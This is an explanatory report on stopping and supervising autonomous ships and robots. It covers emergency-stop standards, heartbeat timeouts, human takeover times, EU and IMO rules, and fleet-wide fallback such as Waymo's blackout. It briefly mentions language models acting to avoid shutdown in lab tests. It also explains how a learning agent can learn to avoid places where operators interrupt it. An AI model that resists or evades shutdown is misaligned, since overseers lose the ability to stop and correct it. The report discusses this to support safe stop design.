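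Basing a safety filter on a world model also brings back the problem of unfamiliar situations. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) shows a world model predicting that a robot would jump from a failure to a safe state, which is physically impossible. A filter that relies on such predictions underestimates the risk and may miss even failures it has learned to recognise.

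*AnySafe* (2025) lets a user give a running robot an image of what it should avoid. In principle, an operator could supply a picture of a diver flag before a ship entered a harbour. The filter would still need a world model that represents a flagged buoy differently from a plain one.

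## Emergency stops and what they must not depend on

The safety layers in the previous section all need some representation of the vessel's surroundings, but an emergency stop should work without one. When a person sees that something is wrong and presses the button, the machine should stop regardless of how its software interprets the scene.

### What the button does

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), better known as ISO 13850, contains the usual design rules. The stop takes priority over every other function in every operating mode, but it must not disable other protection, such as fire suppression. It also latches, meaning that it stays in force until a person resets it, and start commands have no effect in the meantime. The reset must be deliberate, and it only permits a restart, which takes a separate command.

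Designers should also make the stop safe enough that nobody has to think about its effects before pressing it, because people hesitate to press a button that might make things worse. This is easy for a conveyor belt but much harder for a ship.

Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises the three stop categories in the European edition of IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Category 0 cuts the power at once. Category 1 keeps the power on until the machine has stopped under control, then cuts it. Category 2 also stops the machine under control but leaves the power on.

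| Category | Robot arm | Legged robot | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: cut power at once | Brakes hold the joints if it has them; otherwise the arm falls, and a powered gripper may drop its load | Collapses, perhaps onto someone | Coasts without propulsion, then drifts |
| 1: brake, then cut power | Slows under control, then the brakes hold it | Sits down, then switches off | Runs the engine astern until it stops, then drifts |
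| 2: brake and keep power | Motors hold the arm still, but a faulty command could move it | Stands and balances, but falls if its controller fails | Holds position on thrusters, which are dangerous to anyone in the water nearby |

Good mechanical design can make a power cut safe. On mobile robots made by MiR, the manual stop button triggers a category 0 stop and spring-applied brakes engage. Like the train brake, these brakes engage when power is lost. But a ship has nothing solid to brake against unless the water is shallow enough to anchor.

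ISO lists only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops, and on a ship both end in drifting. Category 2 would keep the ship in place, but it relies on the power supply and the controller, either of which may have failed. A ship therefore needs one command that removes thrust immediately, for when a swimmer is near the propeller, and a separate one that puts the ship into a suitable fallback state, for nearly everything else. The drawback is that the operator has to choose between them, which the rule about not having to think was meant to avoid.

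### Stopping a machine from a distance

A remote stop command travels over a link that may have failed. Designers therefore have the control station send a regular message, called a heartbeat, and the vessel responds on its own when the messages stop arriving. The timeout is the longest gap between messages allowed before the vessel responds.

A short timeout causes false stops, because radio links lose messages all the time. Suppose the station sends *N* messages a day, each with an independent chance *p* of getting lost, and the vessel stops after *n* missing messages in a row. The expected number of false stops a day is about

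$$F \approx N\,(1-p)\,p^{n}$$

The table is based on ten messages a second for 10 hours a day, or 360,000 messages a day, each with a 1% chance of being lost. The distances show how far a vessel travels during the timeout, before it begins to stop.

| Missing messages | Timeout | False stops | Distance at 5 knots | Distance at 30 knots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 s | 36 a day | 0.5 m | 3 m |
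| 3 | 0.3 s | 1 every 3 days | 0.8 m | 5 m |
| 4 | 0.4 s | 1 every 9 months | 1 m | 6 m |
| 50 | 5 s | Practically none | 13 m | 77 m |

Real losses come in bursts, so four missing messages may not be as good a choice as it looks on these numbers. If a harbour crane blocks the signal for two seconds four times a day, each of the three shorter timeouts produces four extra false stops a day, and only the five-second timeout avoids them.

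The right timeout depends on the vessel. For the large ship that needs 3,000 metres to stop from 15 knots, a five-second timeout adds only 39 metres, while a false stop in a shipping lane could be serious. A small boat at 30 knots near other craft needs a much shorter timeout, even though this causes more false stops. The system can also respond in stages, for example by slowing down after one second without a signal and entering a fallback state after ten.

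A lost link shows only that nobody can reach the vessel, while a pressed button suggests that the vessel is doing something wrong. Cutting the engine is therefore usually too drastic a response to a lost link, and holding position or continuing to a waiting area may be safer. When the link returns, the vessel should not set off again until a person has released it, because people nearby may have assumed it was out of action.

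A heartbeat message proves only that the device producing it is running. The vessel will carry on after the operator's screen has frozen if the radio produces the heartbeat, or after the operator has fallen asleep if the operator's computer does. The vessel's heartbeat timer should be separate from the computer that runs the learned model, because a crashed computer can't detect missing messages.

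### Keeping the learned model out of the stop channel

The whole stop channel, from the button to the brakes or the power supply, should be separate from the learned model. An operator presses the button because the system is behaving badly, and the model may be the reason. A stop command sent as an input to the model works only if the model responds to it correctly, in a situation that may be unlike anything in its training data. Retraining could also change that response without anyone noticing. In laboratory tests, some language models have acted to avoid being shut down.

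A simple channel is also much easier to assess. MiR rates its manual stop at 4.29 dangerous failures per million hours, about one in 27 years of continuous use. Engineers can calculate this rate for switches and relays because those parts wear out and break in known ways, but a learned model has no fixed failure rate to calculate.

A controlled stop needs a controller. On some legged robots, the only software that can keep the machine upright is a learned model, and a robot that loses it in mid-stride will fall. A reasonable compromise is to give the normal controller a fixed time, say two seconds, to sit the robot down, after which an independent timer cuts the power whether or not the robot is down. The learned model can then make the stop gentler but can't prevent it. For a ship, the equivalent is a simple backup controller that runs the engine astern or holds position, with a direct way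 to cut the thrust if that controller also fails.

### Two drone-boat accidents

In the summer of 2025, the US Navy had two accidents with uncrewed boats off California within weeks of each other. Both involved a boat that people had reason to think was stopped, so they are relevant to emergency stops even though no published account mentions anyone pressing one.

The first happened on 23 June in the Channel Islands Harbor Marina, as a support boat towed an uncrewed vessel out of the harbour. The Navy command in charge told DefenseScoop, a defence news site, that the vessel had received an "inadvertent command" that turned its engine on. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*.

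In July, a drone boat stalled during a test. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water, Reuters reported in August 2025 from videos of the crash. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identified the stalled boat from the footage as probably a Saronic Corsair and the other as probably a BlackSea Technologies GARC.

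The causes are still unclear. The Maritime Executive attributes the engine command to a human participant, but the Navy command did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a technical fault had caused it. An anonymous source told Reuters that both accidents combined human error with software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of those suppliers. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

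The July collision showed that a stopped vessel is still an obstacle. It can't get out of the way, and other vessels may be following plans that assume it has moved on. An emergency stop at sea should therefore cut thrust, switch on the right lights and signals, and report the vessel's position to any other autonomous craft in the exercise. The lights, signals and position reporting must still have power after the stop. Someone also has to keep other craft away from the stopped vessel until it is under way or under tow.

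The towing accident shows the difference between stopping an engine and isolating it. A stopped engine can start again on command, but an isolated engine can't, because someone has physically disconnected it from its fuel, starter or power supply and secured the disconnection. ISO likewise does not count an emergency stop as protection against unexpected start-up. A latched stop would have blocked an ordinary start command, but if someone had reset it by mistake and a start command had followed, the result would have been the same as in June. Before anyone attaches a tow line or works near a propeller, they should isolate the propulsion and leave the lights, radio and pumps running.

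### How a learning system responds to stops

Stopping a machine has no effect on a model that has finished learning, but a system that keeps learning may treat stops as part of its task and change its behaviour to avoid them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Trips outside therefore earn 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners consider the outdoor work more important.

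Whether this happens depends on the learning method. Q-learning and Sarsa are two classic forms of reinforcement learning. Both keep a table of scores *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimate the future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, they move the old score towards a target. With *r* as the reward received, *s*′ as the new state and γ as the weight given to the future, the targets are

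$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'_{\text{taken}})$$

Q-learning assumes that the best available action will come next. Sarsa uses the action that actually came next, even if an operator forced it.

The following example adapts one of Orseau and Armstrong's to a survey boat. In open water, the boat can stay there and earn 0.9, or enter a channel and earn 1. In the channel, it earns 1 if it carries on and 0 if an operator stops it, which happens half the time. Either way, it then returns to open water. With γ = 0.5, the scores for the choice in open water settle at these values:

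| Method | Enter the channel | Stay in open water | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 2.0 | 0.9 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.9 | Enter |
| Sarsa | 1 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1.7 | 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 1.8 | Stay |

Q-learning assigns a value of 2.0 to being in the channel, because it counts the stops against the action "stop" and calculates the value as if the boat will carry on next time. Sarsa assigns the same position only 1.4, because half the visits end in a stop. The Sarsa boat therefore learns to keep away from the place where people stop it. Orseau and Armstrong correct this with a small change to Sarsa, which updates its score after a stop with an action drawn from the boat's own policy instead of the forced one.

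They prove that Q-learning and the corrected Sarsa are *safely interruptible*, meaning that any bias from the stops disappears in the long run. The proof assumes:

- a finite number of states and actions, with every state reachable from every other, so no mistake is permanent;
- rewards with fixed limits, and learning steps that shrink at a suitable rate;
- endless exploration, so that the system tries every action in every state infinitely often, while its own choices become less and less random.

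If operators always stopped the boat in the channel, it would never find out what carrying on there earns. To meet the exploration requirement, the system in the proof therefore ignores some presses of the button. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules, with its constant set to 1, a press has a 90% chance of working on the hundredth visit to a state and a 99% chance on the ten-thousandth. A designer can start closer to 100% but can't start at 100%. This is acceptable in a simulator, but a real emergency stop has to work every time.

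Ships also violate the other assumptions, because a sinking is permanent and the controllers in modern robots use neural networks instead of finite tables. Developers often train these controllers with policy-search methods, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. They also warn that deleting the interrupted runs from the training data is likely to introduce another bias.

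A ship that ignores its stops when learning can miss useful information. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have specified the right rewards, in which case a stop carries no information about the task. But if operators keep stopping the survey boat because there are divers in the channel, the Sarsa boat learns something useful that the Q-learning boat misses. A safely interruptible system also acts as if nobody will ever stop it again, so it has no reason to keep to waters where a stop would be harmless. For a ship, it seems best to keep stops out of the learning process, as Orseau and Armstrong propose, and have people review each one. If a stop revealed a real danger, they can add that danger to the rewards or the safety layer.

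### What European law will require

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), will apply from 20 January 2027. The *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* changed the date from 14 January, which some pages still give. The Regulation is the most detailed law on how self-learning machines have to stop, but it would not have covered the Navy's boats because it excludes seagoing vessels, the machinery installed on them and military machinery.

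Its general rules on the priority, latching and reset of emergency stops closely follow ISO's. The stop may back up other safeguards but not replace them, and manufacturers can leave it out if it would not reduce the risk. Manufacturers must also prevent any part from drifting dangerously from its stopping position, a requirement few ships could meet.

The Regulation's general section on stopping does not apply to the travelling function of mobile machines, which has separate braking requirements. Remote-controlled machines must stop automatically and immediately if no "validation signal" arrives within a specified time (a heartbeat with a timeout). A remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine may only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position and state, and only while able to see its working area, directly or indirectly. The machine must not be able to operate if this supervisory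 function is inactive.

The Regulation adds limits for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour". These systems may not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. Manufacturers must enable recording of safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. Safety components that evolve through machine learning need the strictest conformity assessment, which involves an independent body. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is debatable whether the term covers a model that stops learning before sale.

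Under a later law, the EU AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems stopped applying directly to machinery on 27 July 2026, and the European Commission must write equivalent ones into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the resulting gap of up to two years, during which machinery has no binding AI-specific rules on matters such as data governance. The criticism is fair, but the requirements for stopping don't depend on the new rules and will apply from January.

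## What people can do when the system asks for help

A person can press an emergency stop without knowing what has gone wrong. Most other kinds of help require more knowledge, which takes time to acquire.

### Four kinds of help

People who look after an autonomous ship have at least four different jobs. The times in the table are rough.

| Job | What the person has to know | Time available | If nobody responds |
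|---|---|---|---|
| Approve an action beforehand | The plan, its limits and its fallback states | Hours or days | The ship doesn't begin |
| Answer a question | One fact or choice, with a picture and the options | Seconds to minutes | The ship follows a default fixed in advance |
| Take over control | The ship's position, speed and condition, the traffic, and who is steering | Seconds to minutes | The ship enters a fallback state |
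| Plan the recovery | What went wrong, and how long the fallback state can last | Minutes to days | The ship stays in the fallback state |

Answering a question is usually much easier than taking over. Suppose the ship approaching the diver flag sends its operator one image and asks what is flying from the buoy. An operator who knows the flag can answer in a few seconds, but to take over they would also need to know the ship's speed and where the other traffic is. The operator won't get the question, though, if the ship's model labels the object a buoy with high confidence.

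*Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023) describes a ship whose automation should have asked for help. In March 2019 the cruise ship *Viking Sky* was off the Norwegian coast in a storm, with 1,373 people on board. The safety system responded to low oil readings by shutting down the diesel generators, which also powered the propulsion. The ship drifted towards the shore and came within ten minutes and one ship's length of running aground.

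Porathe, writing before the final accident report, argues that the generators were only at risk of damage. The crew could have accepted that risk and kept them running until the ship reached sheltered water, about half an hour away. The first alarm that afternoon came about eight minutes before the first shutdown, so there was time to ask the crew to decide.

### The time budget

Help arrives in time only if six steps fit into the time that the hazard allows:

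$$t_{\text{alert}} + t_{\text{attention}} + t_{\text{understanding}} + t_{\text{decision}} + t_{\text{command}} + t_{\text{ship}} \leq \frac{d}{v}$$

Here *d* is the distance to the hazard and *v* is the speed at which the ship and the hazard approach each other. The first term is the time from when the hazard could be detected to when the alert appears. If the system waits 30 seconds for a slow model before it alerts anyone, the operator has 30 seconds less to respond. The last term is the time the ship takes to respond to the command.

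A ship travelling at 10 knots (5.14 m/s) reaches a hazard 600 metres ahead in about 117 seconds. If a person needs 20 seconds to take over, 97 seconds remain for the ship to respond. A three-minute takeover would end about a minute after the ship reached the hazard. If the hazard is another ship approaching head-on at 10 knots, the two meet in about 58 seconds.

Larger ships need most of the 600 metres for the manoeuvre itself. The next table shows how long each vessel would take to cover the remaining distance at 10 knots. The ferry brakes at 0.1 m/s², as in the earlier stopping example. The two ships need 4.5 ship lengths to turn, the limit in IMO's manoeuvring standards.

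| Vessel | Manoeuvre | Distance needed | Time left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m ferry | Stop | 132 m | 91 seconds |
| 100 m ship | Turn 90 degrees | 450 m | 29 seconds |
| 200 m ship | Turn 90 degrees | 900 m | None |

For the 200-metre ship, the alert would have to come about 1,800 metres before the hazard to give people three minutes. These figures are somewhat cautious, because a smaller turn may be enough to miss a small object.

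UDV's *Takeover times in highly automated driving (level3)* describes a simulator study by German accident researchers in which 60 people had to take back control of an automated car. After a heavily distracting drive, 90% of them had looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals after 6 to 7 seconds, and had switched off the automation after 7 to 8 seconds. These drivers were already in the driver's seat with the road in front of them. The times measure physical actions, and a driver can hold the wheel before understanding what is happening.

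### Twenty seconds in a canal

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested takeovers of small ferries in a simulator. The 32 participants were 16 licensed navigators and 16 people who regularly played computer games. Each completed a handover, in which the automation detected the problem, and then a takeover, in which the participant had to detect it. The researchers varied five conditions:

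- whether the participant was a navigator or a gamer;
- whether the participant had watched passively for 5 or 30 minutes beforehand;
- whether the participant supervised one vessel or three;
- whether 20 or 60 seconds were available;
- whether a decision support system was available.

Participants performed worse with three vessels, with 20 seconds and without decision support. Neither group did better than the other, and the longer wait had only minor effects.

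*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for collisions in the same experiment. The simulated ferry was 8.4 metres long and crossed a canal in Trondheim at 3 knots. When a boat came within 40 metres, the ferry slowed to a stop to let it pass, as its designers intended. This left the ferry in the path of a second boat, which would hit it unless the participant took over.

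Every participant who had 60 seconds took over before the collision, but among those who had 20 seconds, the share who did so depended on the other conditions. Some participants received support, which Cheng and colleagues describe as a warning to take over.

| 20 seconds available | One ferry | Three ferries |
|---|---|---|
| With a warning | 100% | 75% |
| Without a warning | 75% | 0% |

A quarter of the takeovers failed when either drawback was present alone, and all of them failed when both were present. Every figure is a multiple of 25%, which suggests that each combination of conditions had only a few runs, so a few more participants could change the figures considerably. The direction of the effects is more reliable. For takeover time, the p-values were below 0.0001 for the time available, 0.007 for the warning and 0.035 for the number of ferries. The three-ferry condition also had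 15 other boats instead of fewer than ten, so part of its effect may come from the heavier traffic.

Many people who took over in time still had little room left. Cheng and colleagues called a takeover adequate if both boats were still more than about 15 metres away, the combined length of the ferry and one boat. In their statistical model, 69% of takeovers were adequate with 60 seconds available and 20% with 20 seconds.

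The steering that followed was poor too. In the model, the probability of adequate steering is 12%, of failure 13%, and of something in between 75%. Adequate steering meant keeping both boats at the same minimum distance and following a strategy that the participant could describe afterwards. That is a strict standard for a canal about 100 metres wide, and most people who missed it still avoided a collision.

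The result for navigators and gamers is easy to overinterpret. *Human Factor Influences on Supervisory Control of Remotely Operated and Autonomous Vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and Cheng, 2023), which reported on the same experiment a year earlier, found an advantage for gamers in some combinations of conditions. The IMO asks that remote operators be at least as qualified as international standards require seafarers to be. The experiment is weak evidence against the need for those qualifications, because steering a small ferry around two boats with a joystick takes little seamanship.

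The half-hour experiment is also weak evidence that people can stay vigilant, because it was short compared with a normal watch and people in an experiment expect something to happen. A real operator may go for weeks without an alarm that matters. Cheng and colleagues suggest giving supervisors suitable activities to keep them alert. Porathe suggests varying the workload within each shift by mixing quiet ocean passages with port approaches and busy waters.

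### Calling the captain

Some autonomous ships may carry a small crew who rest until the ship calls them. Captains already work similarly, leaving the bridge to a junior officer who calls them when necessary. In a 2025 survey, *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked 47 master mariners how long it takes them to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions.

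The captains said they needed an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. The longest time reported for an emergency was 10 minutes. In the most stressful calls they remembered, they needed 3.1 minutes on average and had 8.1 minutes available. That is a comfortable margin on average, but not every captain had one. Nine of the 47 said they needed five minutes in an emergency, during which a ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles. More experienced captains didn't report shorter times.

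These times come from memory and include the walk to the bridge. Wróbel and colleagues mention other studies with times of around 20 seconds or more for people already in the control room. A remote operator at a console should be closer to those times. Porathe expects that an officer already following a situation could respond within seconds, while an operator who has been busy with another ship would probably need minutes. He proposes giving the ship's software *operator readiness levels*, which indicate how long its operator may take to respond, so that it can request help early enough.

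The officer on the bridge could explain to the captain what was happening, an advantage that a remote operator of an uncrewed ship lacks. In the most stressful calls, 27 of 37 captains found the officer's handover effective. Only 18 rated the automatic alarms and messages effective, and 11 rated them ineffective. On an uncrewed ship, the alarms and messages would also have to provide the information that the officer gave.

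Collision avoidance was the most common reason for the most stressful calls, although these captains had probably dealt with it many times. Wróbel and colleagues suspect that officers often call too late. If officers with years of training ask for help too late, designers should be cautious about assuming that software will be better at judging when to ask.

The survey also shows that a list of reasons to call for help can be incomplete. None of the captains mentioned fire until the researchers asked about their most stressful experience. A designer who asked captains only for the usual reasons would have left fire off the list.

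### One engineer ashore for three ships

In February 2026 the Norwegian company Massterly began a trial in which one person ashore supervised three ships. The ships are the container ship *Yara Birkeland* and *Marit* and *Therese*, which carry goods for the grocery company ASKO. According to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, the company had received approval in July 2025 to operate one vessel from shore and in October to have two vessels per operator.

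In the harder condition of the canal experiment, each person also had three ships, but the two jobs are very different. In the trial, the chief engineer's role moved ashore while bridge crews stayed on the ships. Kongsberg Maritime, which supplies the technology, lists the systems involved as power management, ballast water and deck machinery. The trial was a step forward for remote engineering, but it did not test whether one navigator ashore could take over one of three ships in an emergency.

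The technician who worked the first three-ship shift said that good tools help, but that dialogue with the crew makes the arrangement work. The captains in the survey similarly preferred a person to an alarm. SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land* describes the plan to move the navigator ashore next and then the captain, which would leave fewer people on board to talk to.

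SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, and its partners demonstrated a system for supervising several vessels from shore in the Oslofjord in late May 2026. During normal operation, the crew sees only the most critical information about each vessel. If a vessel has a problem, the system alerts the crew and switches the screens to a full view of it. This should shorten the attention step and help with understanding, though SINTEF gives no takeover times.

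The Dutch research institute MARIN is more cautious about remote navigation on inland waterways. It considers a total loss of the data link, which would also cut off remote help, a critical risk. MARIN wants a competent operator to remain in the wheelhouse unless the vessel has a reliable fallback, such as an autonomous mode that can hold a safe position or track.

### What IMO expects of operators

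Paragraph 8.7.4 of the MASS Code calls for crew and remote operators to have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation, assume responsibility and exercise control. IMO does not specify how much time is ample, and no single figure would suit both a canal ferry and a tanker. But a flag state could ask the owner to state a figure for each type of alert and test it with operators. The test should include the manoeuvre after the takeover, because in the canal experiment 60 seconds was always enough to take over but often not enough to do it well.

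No designer can give an operator more time than the hazard allows. The paragraph therefore in effect requires the ship to detect trouble early, travel slowly enough for the operator to respond, or keep itself safe until somebody is ready to take over.

Under paragraph 8.7.2, operators should always be "able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions without risk to the outcome. It is unrealistic to expect this of people. In the canal, nobody supervising three ferries with 20 seconds and no warning took over in time. The paragraph makes more sense as a design rule, because it limits how many ships one person can supervise. Yet IMO's chapter on manning doesn't cap the number of ships one master may have, though only one master may be responsible for a ship at any given time.

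Section 13.4 of the Code assumes that one workstation may receive alerts from several ships. The workstation should group the alerts by ship and let its operator transfer the alerts for selected ships to another workstation. When an emergency alarm sounds, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control until the emergency is over. A master who does this for one ship will have little attention left for the others.

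The master may work ashore only if the ship is empty. If Massterly's ships followed this rule, their captains could not move ashore until everyone else had left. When command passes to or within a remote operations centre, the new master should have enough time to become fully familiar with the ship before taking responsibility. This is easy to arrange at a planned change of watch but hard during an emergency.

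Under Section 10.7, the software should give operators accurate and unambiguous information, let them check its behaviour at any time, and let them take over quickly enough to minimise risk. For the diver flag, the software could show the camera image next to the model's label so that a person might notice the mistake.

Section 16.5 requires an override that is simple to operate, independent of the systems it controls, and able to give control immediately. The harbour ferry's joystick fits the last requirement poorly because it took full effect only after a transition. If the operator is ashore, the override also can't be fully independent, because the command has to travel over the data link.

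An override should take effect immediately, because people who override a system have usually seen the problem already and any delay is harmful. Handovers need ample time, since the person receiving control may have been looking at another ship and an immediate transfer would put them in charge of something they don't yet understand. Porathe's rule for handovers is that the automation should never stop controlling the ship and leave it to an unprepared operator.

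Operators also need to know who has control. IMO asks that only one location be able to have control at a time, and that the ship and the remote centre both show clearly which location has it. Without a clear display, operators can be unsure, as several were in the harbour trials.

### Responsibility without control

Critics object that these arrangements can make people responsible without giving them real control, so that they are blamed when something goes wrong. Such a person is usually called a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Under the Code, the master stays responsible even while the software steers. Suppose the 100-metre ship in the earlier table raises its alert 40 seconds late. Its operator had only 29 seconds to begin with, so nobody could have prevented the collision, but the record would still show that an operator received an alarm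 and did not act in time.

When automation works well, operators seldom need to intervene, so they lose the skills they need when it fails to handle a situation. Porathe relates this problem, one of the "ironies of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983, to work in a remote centre. He doubts that people who have long lost the skill of manoeuvring a ship could do it fully by hand. It may be safer for them to set a heading and speed, or to move a point on the planned route, and let the software steer.

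Defenders of remote supervision reply that better interfaces can restore control. Porathe has sketched a display to help operators understand a situation quickly, showing the type of problem, the weather, the ship's analysis and the manoeuvre it proposes. Operators can reach alternatives with a click, and a countdown shows when the ship will carry out its proposal. An operator who can't catch up in time can let the ship proceed. Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology took a workstation for remote operators through seven design cycles to make operators feel connected to the vessel, according to Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design*.

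Such displays depend on the software being right about the situation, as Porathe acknowledges. If the software is wrong, a clear display may only lead the operator to accept its mistake sooner.

Manoeuvres that give operators more time are a more robust solution. In the canal experiment with three ferries, the warning raised the share of timely takeovers from 0% to 75%. An extra 40 seconds raised it to 100%, even without the warning. A ship can often provide that time by slowing down as soon as it alerts the operator. If the 40-metre ferry slows from 10 knots to 3, its operator has more than five and a half minutes instead of 91 seconds, and the ferry can still stop before the hazard.

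Large ships gain much less. At the deceleration of 0.01 m/s² assumed earlier, the 200-metre ship would still be moving at about 7 knots when it reached the hazard. It would have to slow down in advance in waters where an alert is likely, and its owner would have to accept a longer voyage.

Neither answer works for the misread diver flag, because the system raises no alert and the operator has to notice the mistake unaided. The canal runs without a warning were similar, but the danger here is less obvious than an approaching boat. It would be unreasonable to rely on an operator with several ships to catch such a mistake, or to call the operator negligent for missing it.

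Good records would make it easier to assign blame fairly. IMO asks for logs detailed enough to reconstruct automated decisions, and for software that auditors can trace to the organisations responsible for it. Investigators could use the logs to establish when the alert appeared, what the operator could see and how many seconds remained. They could then compare the operator's response with those of trained operators in tests under the same conditions. If most trained operators also failed, the fault would lie with the design or the staffing. The minimum storage period in the Code is only 30 days, so investigators would need to secure the logs quickly.

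## When a whole fleet falls back at once

An operator with three ships can help only one of them at a time. This works when the ships need help at different times, but not when one event sends all three into a fallback state at once.

Suppose a company runs 800 driverless cars, each of which spends 1% of its time stopped and waiting for help. If the cars stop for unrelated reasons, about eight are waiting at any moment, and almost never more than 20. If they always stop for the same reason, either none are waiting or all 800 are. Each car's record looks the same in both cases, so assessing cars one at a time can't distinguish the two. Traffic can usually get around one stopped car, but hundreds can block the roads of a district, holding up ambulances and each other.

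| What the vehicles share | How it can affect many of them at once |
|---|---|
| Surroundings | A power cut, fog or a storm reaches them all |
| Learned model | They make the same mistake in the same place |
| Network or cloud service | One outage cuts them all off |
| Human helpers | Requests arrive faster than people can answer |
| Places of refuge | Depots, kerbs or anchorages fill up or become unusable |

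### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

Fortune (2025) reported that a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator in a filing that a car may also send a remote helper a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and that it then waits for an answer.

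Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. The company began returning cars to its depot at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the confirmation requests began to rise far above their usual volume, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., told the cars to pull over and park, and then brought them back in waves.

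The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Cars also stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, which Waymo denies, that would be only about one stop for every four crossings. The driving software handled most junctions, but the minority of cars that waited for people still caused serious trouble.

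In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's transport, emergency, fire and police departments identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. They believe they missed many more. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another car held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo to make room for other crews. Waymo's account of the trouble doesn't begin until 5 p.m., though that car may have stopped for some other reason.

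Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Suspending service prevents new trips, but somebody still has to deal with the cars already in the road. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. The mayor then phoned Waymo's chief executive, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

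At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. This suggests the hotline was not independent of the queue it was supposed to bypass. There had been an earlier warning in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls during an emergency without an effective response, and Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor.

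Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights. Its staff can also mark a region as blacked out, so the cars there have more context and send fewer requests. The company told the regulator that the blackout raised no safety issue that needed new rules. The city disagrees, and wants operators to write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and to test those plans with local agencies.

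The city has the better argument, because both fixes are specific to traffic lights and the next surge may have another cause. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis would respond properly to an earthquake. An earthquake could also bring down the phone networks, leaving the cars with no way to request help.

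### How a queue of questions stops a fleet

Suppose that a blackout makes each of 800 cars ask 12 questions per hour of driving. Twenty helpers take 30 seconds over each answer, so each can give 120 an hour:

$$800 \times 12 = 9{,}600 \text{ requests an hour} \qquad\qquad 20 \times 120 = 2{,}400 \text{ answers an hour}$$

The backlog starts to grow by 7,200 an hour, or 120 a minute. It can't keep growing that fast, because a waiting car asks no further questions. When *b* cars are waiting, the hourly growth is

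$$12\,(800 - b) - 2{,}400$$

which reaches zero at *b* = 600. About 380 cars are waiting after five minutes and 570 after fifteen. From then on, only about 200 cars are moving at any time. The average car drives for five minutes, then spends 15 minutes getting an answer that takes 30 seconds to give.

This is far worse than the real blackout, when the cars averaged fewer than two long stops each over 11 hours. The next table compares some remedies, ignoring random variation in when the questions arrive.

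| Change | Cars waiting | Time to get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 15 minutes |
| Twice as many helpers | 400 | 5 minutes |
| 2 questions per hour of driving instead of 12 | 13 | 30 seconds |
| Urgent requests first, if they are 5% of the total | 600 | 30 seconds if urgent, otherwise 16 minutes |
| Car acts by itself after 60 seconds without an answer | 133 at most | 60 seconds at most |

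Hiring more people is an expensive solution. It would take 73 helpers to keep up, and most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day.

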